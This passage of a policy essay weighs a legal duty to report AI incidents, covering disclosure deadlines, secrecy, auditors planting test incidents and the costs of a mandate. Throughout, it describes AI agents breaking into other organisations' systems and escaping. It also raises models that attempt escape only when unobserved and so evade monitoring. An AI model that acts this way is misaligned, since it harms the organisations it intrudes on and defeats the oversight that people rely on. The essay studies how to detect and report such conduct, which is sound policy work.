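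Existing regulators should still handle many of the failures. Bommasani and colleagues observe that these regulators could often act on reports without new powers over AI. A bank supervisor, for example, can already order a bank to stop using a faulty system. The new body could receive all the reports and forward each one to the relevant regulator, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with reports of oil spills and railway accidents.

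### What stays secret, and what do people hear back?

A lab whose agent has entered another organisation's systems should tell that organisation's security staff before anyone else, directly and within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent did it. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for reports on incidents like the Hugging Face attack, so that companies can concentrate on limiting the damage. That is reasonable for the full report, but a victim can't change its passwords in response to a break-in it hasn't heard about. The police might sometimes need a delay, which they should have to request in writing and renew every month.

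Other deployers of the same model need a warning as soon as they can act to protect themselves, but it doesn't have to name the company that reported the problem. The authority could wait to inform the public until the lab has fixed the flaw or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days before publishing a software flaw. The authority would then publish the date, the model, the kind of harm and the names of the lab and the deployer. It would keep trade secrets and employees' names confidential indefinitely.

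The FRONTIER Act would require more secrecy. Only officials with a specific need could see incident reports, and from 2028 Congress would receive a yearly anonymised summary. The bill would also exempt auditors' assessment reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Too much secrecy can keep reports from the officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of labs' assessments of their unreleased models, because those assessments may matter most to the federal government. They note that the EU's AI Act lets European officials share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

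People who file reports should also hear what came of them. Wei and Heim report that some US railroads left their industry's near-miss scheme because they thought it was ineffective. The authority could, for example, tell Larkfield within a month that six other companies had had the same problem and that Orrin had released a correction. This would take an official a few minutes and show Larkfield's staff that their report had been useful.

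### How could anyone check that labs report everything?

The FRONTIER Act would make the larger labs hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all relevant records and would check whether the lab follows its own safety framework, including its process for identifying incidents. But a lab that follows its process can still miss incidents if the process is poor.

Break-ins are so rare that random checks of the logs would probably miss them. It would be better to search for specific warning signs, such as connections to unfamiliar servers, and to compare the lab's logs with records that the agents can't alter.

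The auditor could also plant test incidents. For example, it could have agents enter 20 decoy servers and count how many of these events reach the staff who file reports. If 14 do, the lab's reporting rate is about 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise, and real break-ins may be harder to spot than staged ones. But the test would let the authority estimate under-reporting, which it can't do from the reports alone.

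### The case against a new mandate

Nobody has shown that a duty to report AI incidents prevents harm, which gives opponents a strong argument. Even Wei and Heim, who want to help policymakers design such a duty, did not weigh its costs against its benefits, and they accept that other policies might work better. When Canada made hospitals report drug reactions, it received less than 6% of the reports it expected. Labs have also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face attack although its duty to do so was uncertain, published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Under a mandate, labs might instead file the shortest report their lawyers consider safe.

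But voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare break-in. Other laws won't reliably fill the gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to gain access, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. The lack of evidence is still a good reason to start with a narrow reporting duty.

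**Cost to small firms.** Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that it spares smaller companies by tying coverage to large investments in AI, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This is true of the audit requirement. The duty to report incidents has no investment minimum, though few small companies could afford to train a model that crosses the computing threshold.

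A duty on deployers would be much more expensive. If a law covered 50,000 small businesses and each spent 40 hours a year on compliance at $60 an hour, the total would be $120 million a year. If only 500 of them had anything useful to report, each useful report would cost $240,000. Most small deployers should therefore have to report only deaths and serious injuries, and could leave log-keeping to their supplier. A small company that lets an agent prescribe medicines or move customers' money should have the full duty, because its failures can be as harmful as a large company's.

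**Mandatory reporting can discourage labs from monitoring.** Suppose a lab's agents break out ten times a year and each report costs the lab $2 million in staff time and bad publicity. Better monitoring that raises the share it discovers from 40% to 80% would add four reports, at a cost of $8 million. A lab could easily decide not to buy the monitoring. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum standards for risk assessments and by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. The law could also count the reporting deadline from when a monitor first flags an event, so that a lab gains nothing by leaving alerts unread.

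A fall in reports could even be a bad sign. The Canary commentary points out that a lab can reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by accidentally training it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases. Planted incidents would not reveal a model trained the second way, so the authority would also need outside tests of how models behave when they seem to be unobserved.

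**Security flaws and trade secrets.** A database of unrepaired AI flaws would be valuable to hackers and foreign governments. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. The authority can reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive material, such as logs and model details, at the lab for investigators to read there. The lab would send only a digital fingerprint of those files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. Some risk would remain, because even a brief description of a new kind of attack can help someone repeat it.

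Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements at 22 US federal agencies. Adding another for AI incidents could take security staff away from stopping an attack. If an AI incident also exposes personal data or involves a faulty medical device, one form with a few extra questions about the AI should satisfy every rule that requires the same facts. Legislators would have to write this into the older laws too, because a new agency can't excuse a company from another agency's rules.

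Legislators could also make the duty expire after, for example, five years unless an independent review found that labs were reporting a larger share of planted incidents and that deployers had acted on the authority's warnings. This would give critics the test they say is missing and give the authority a strong reason to read its reports.
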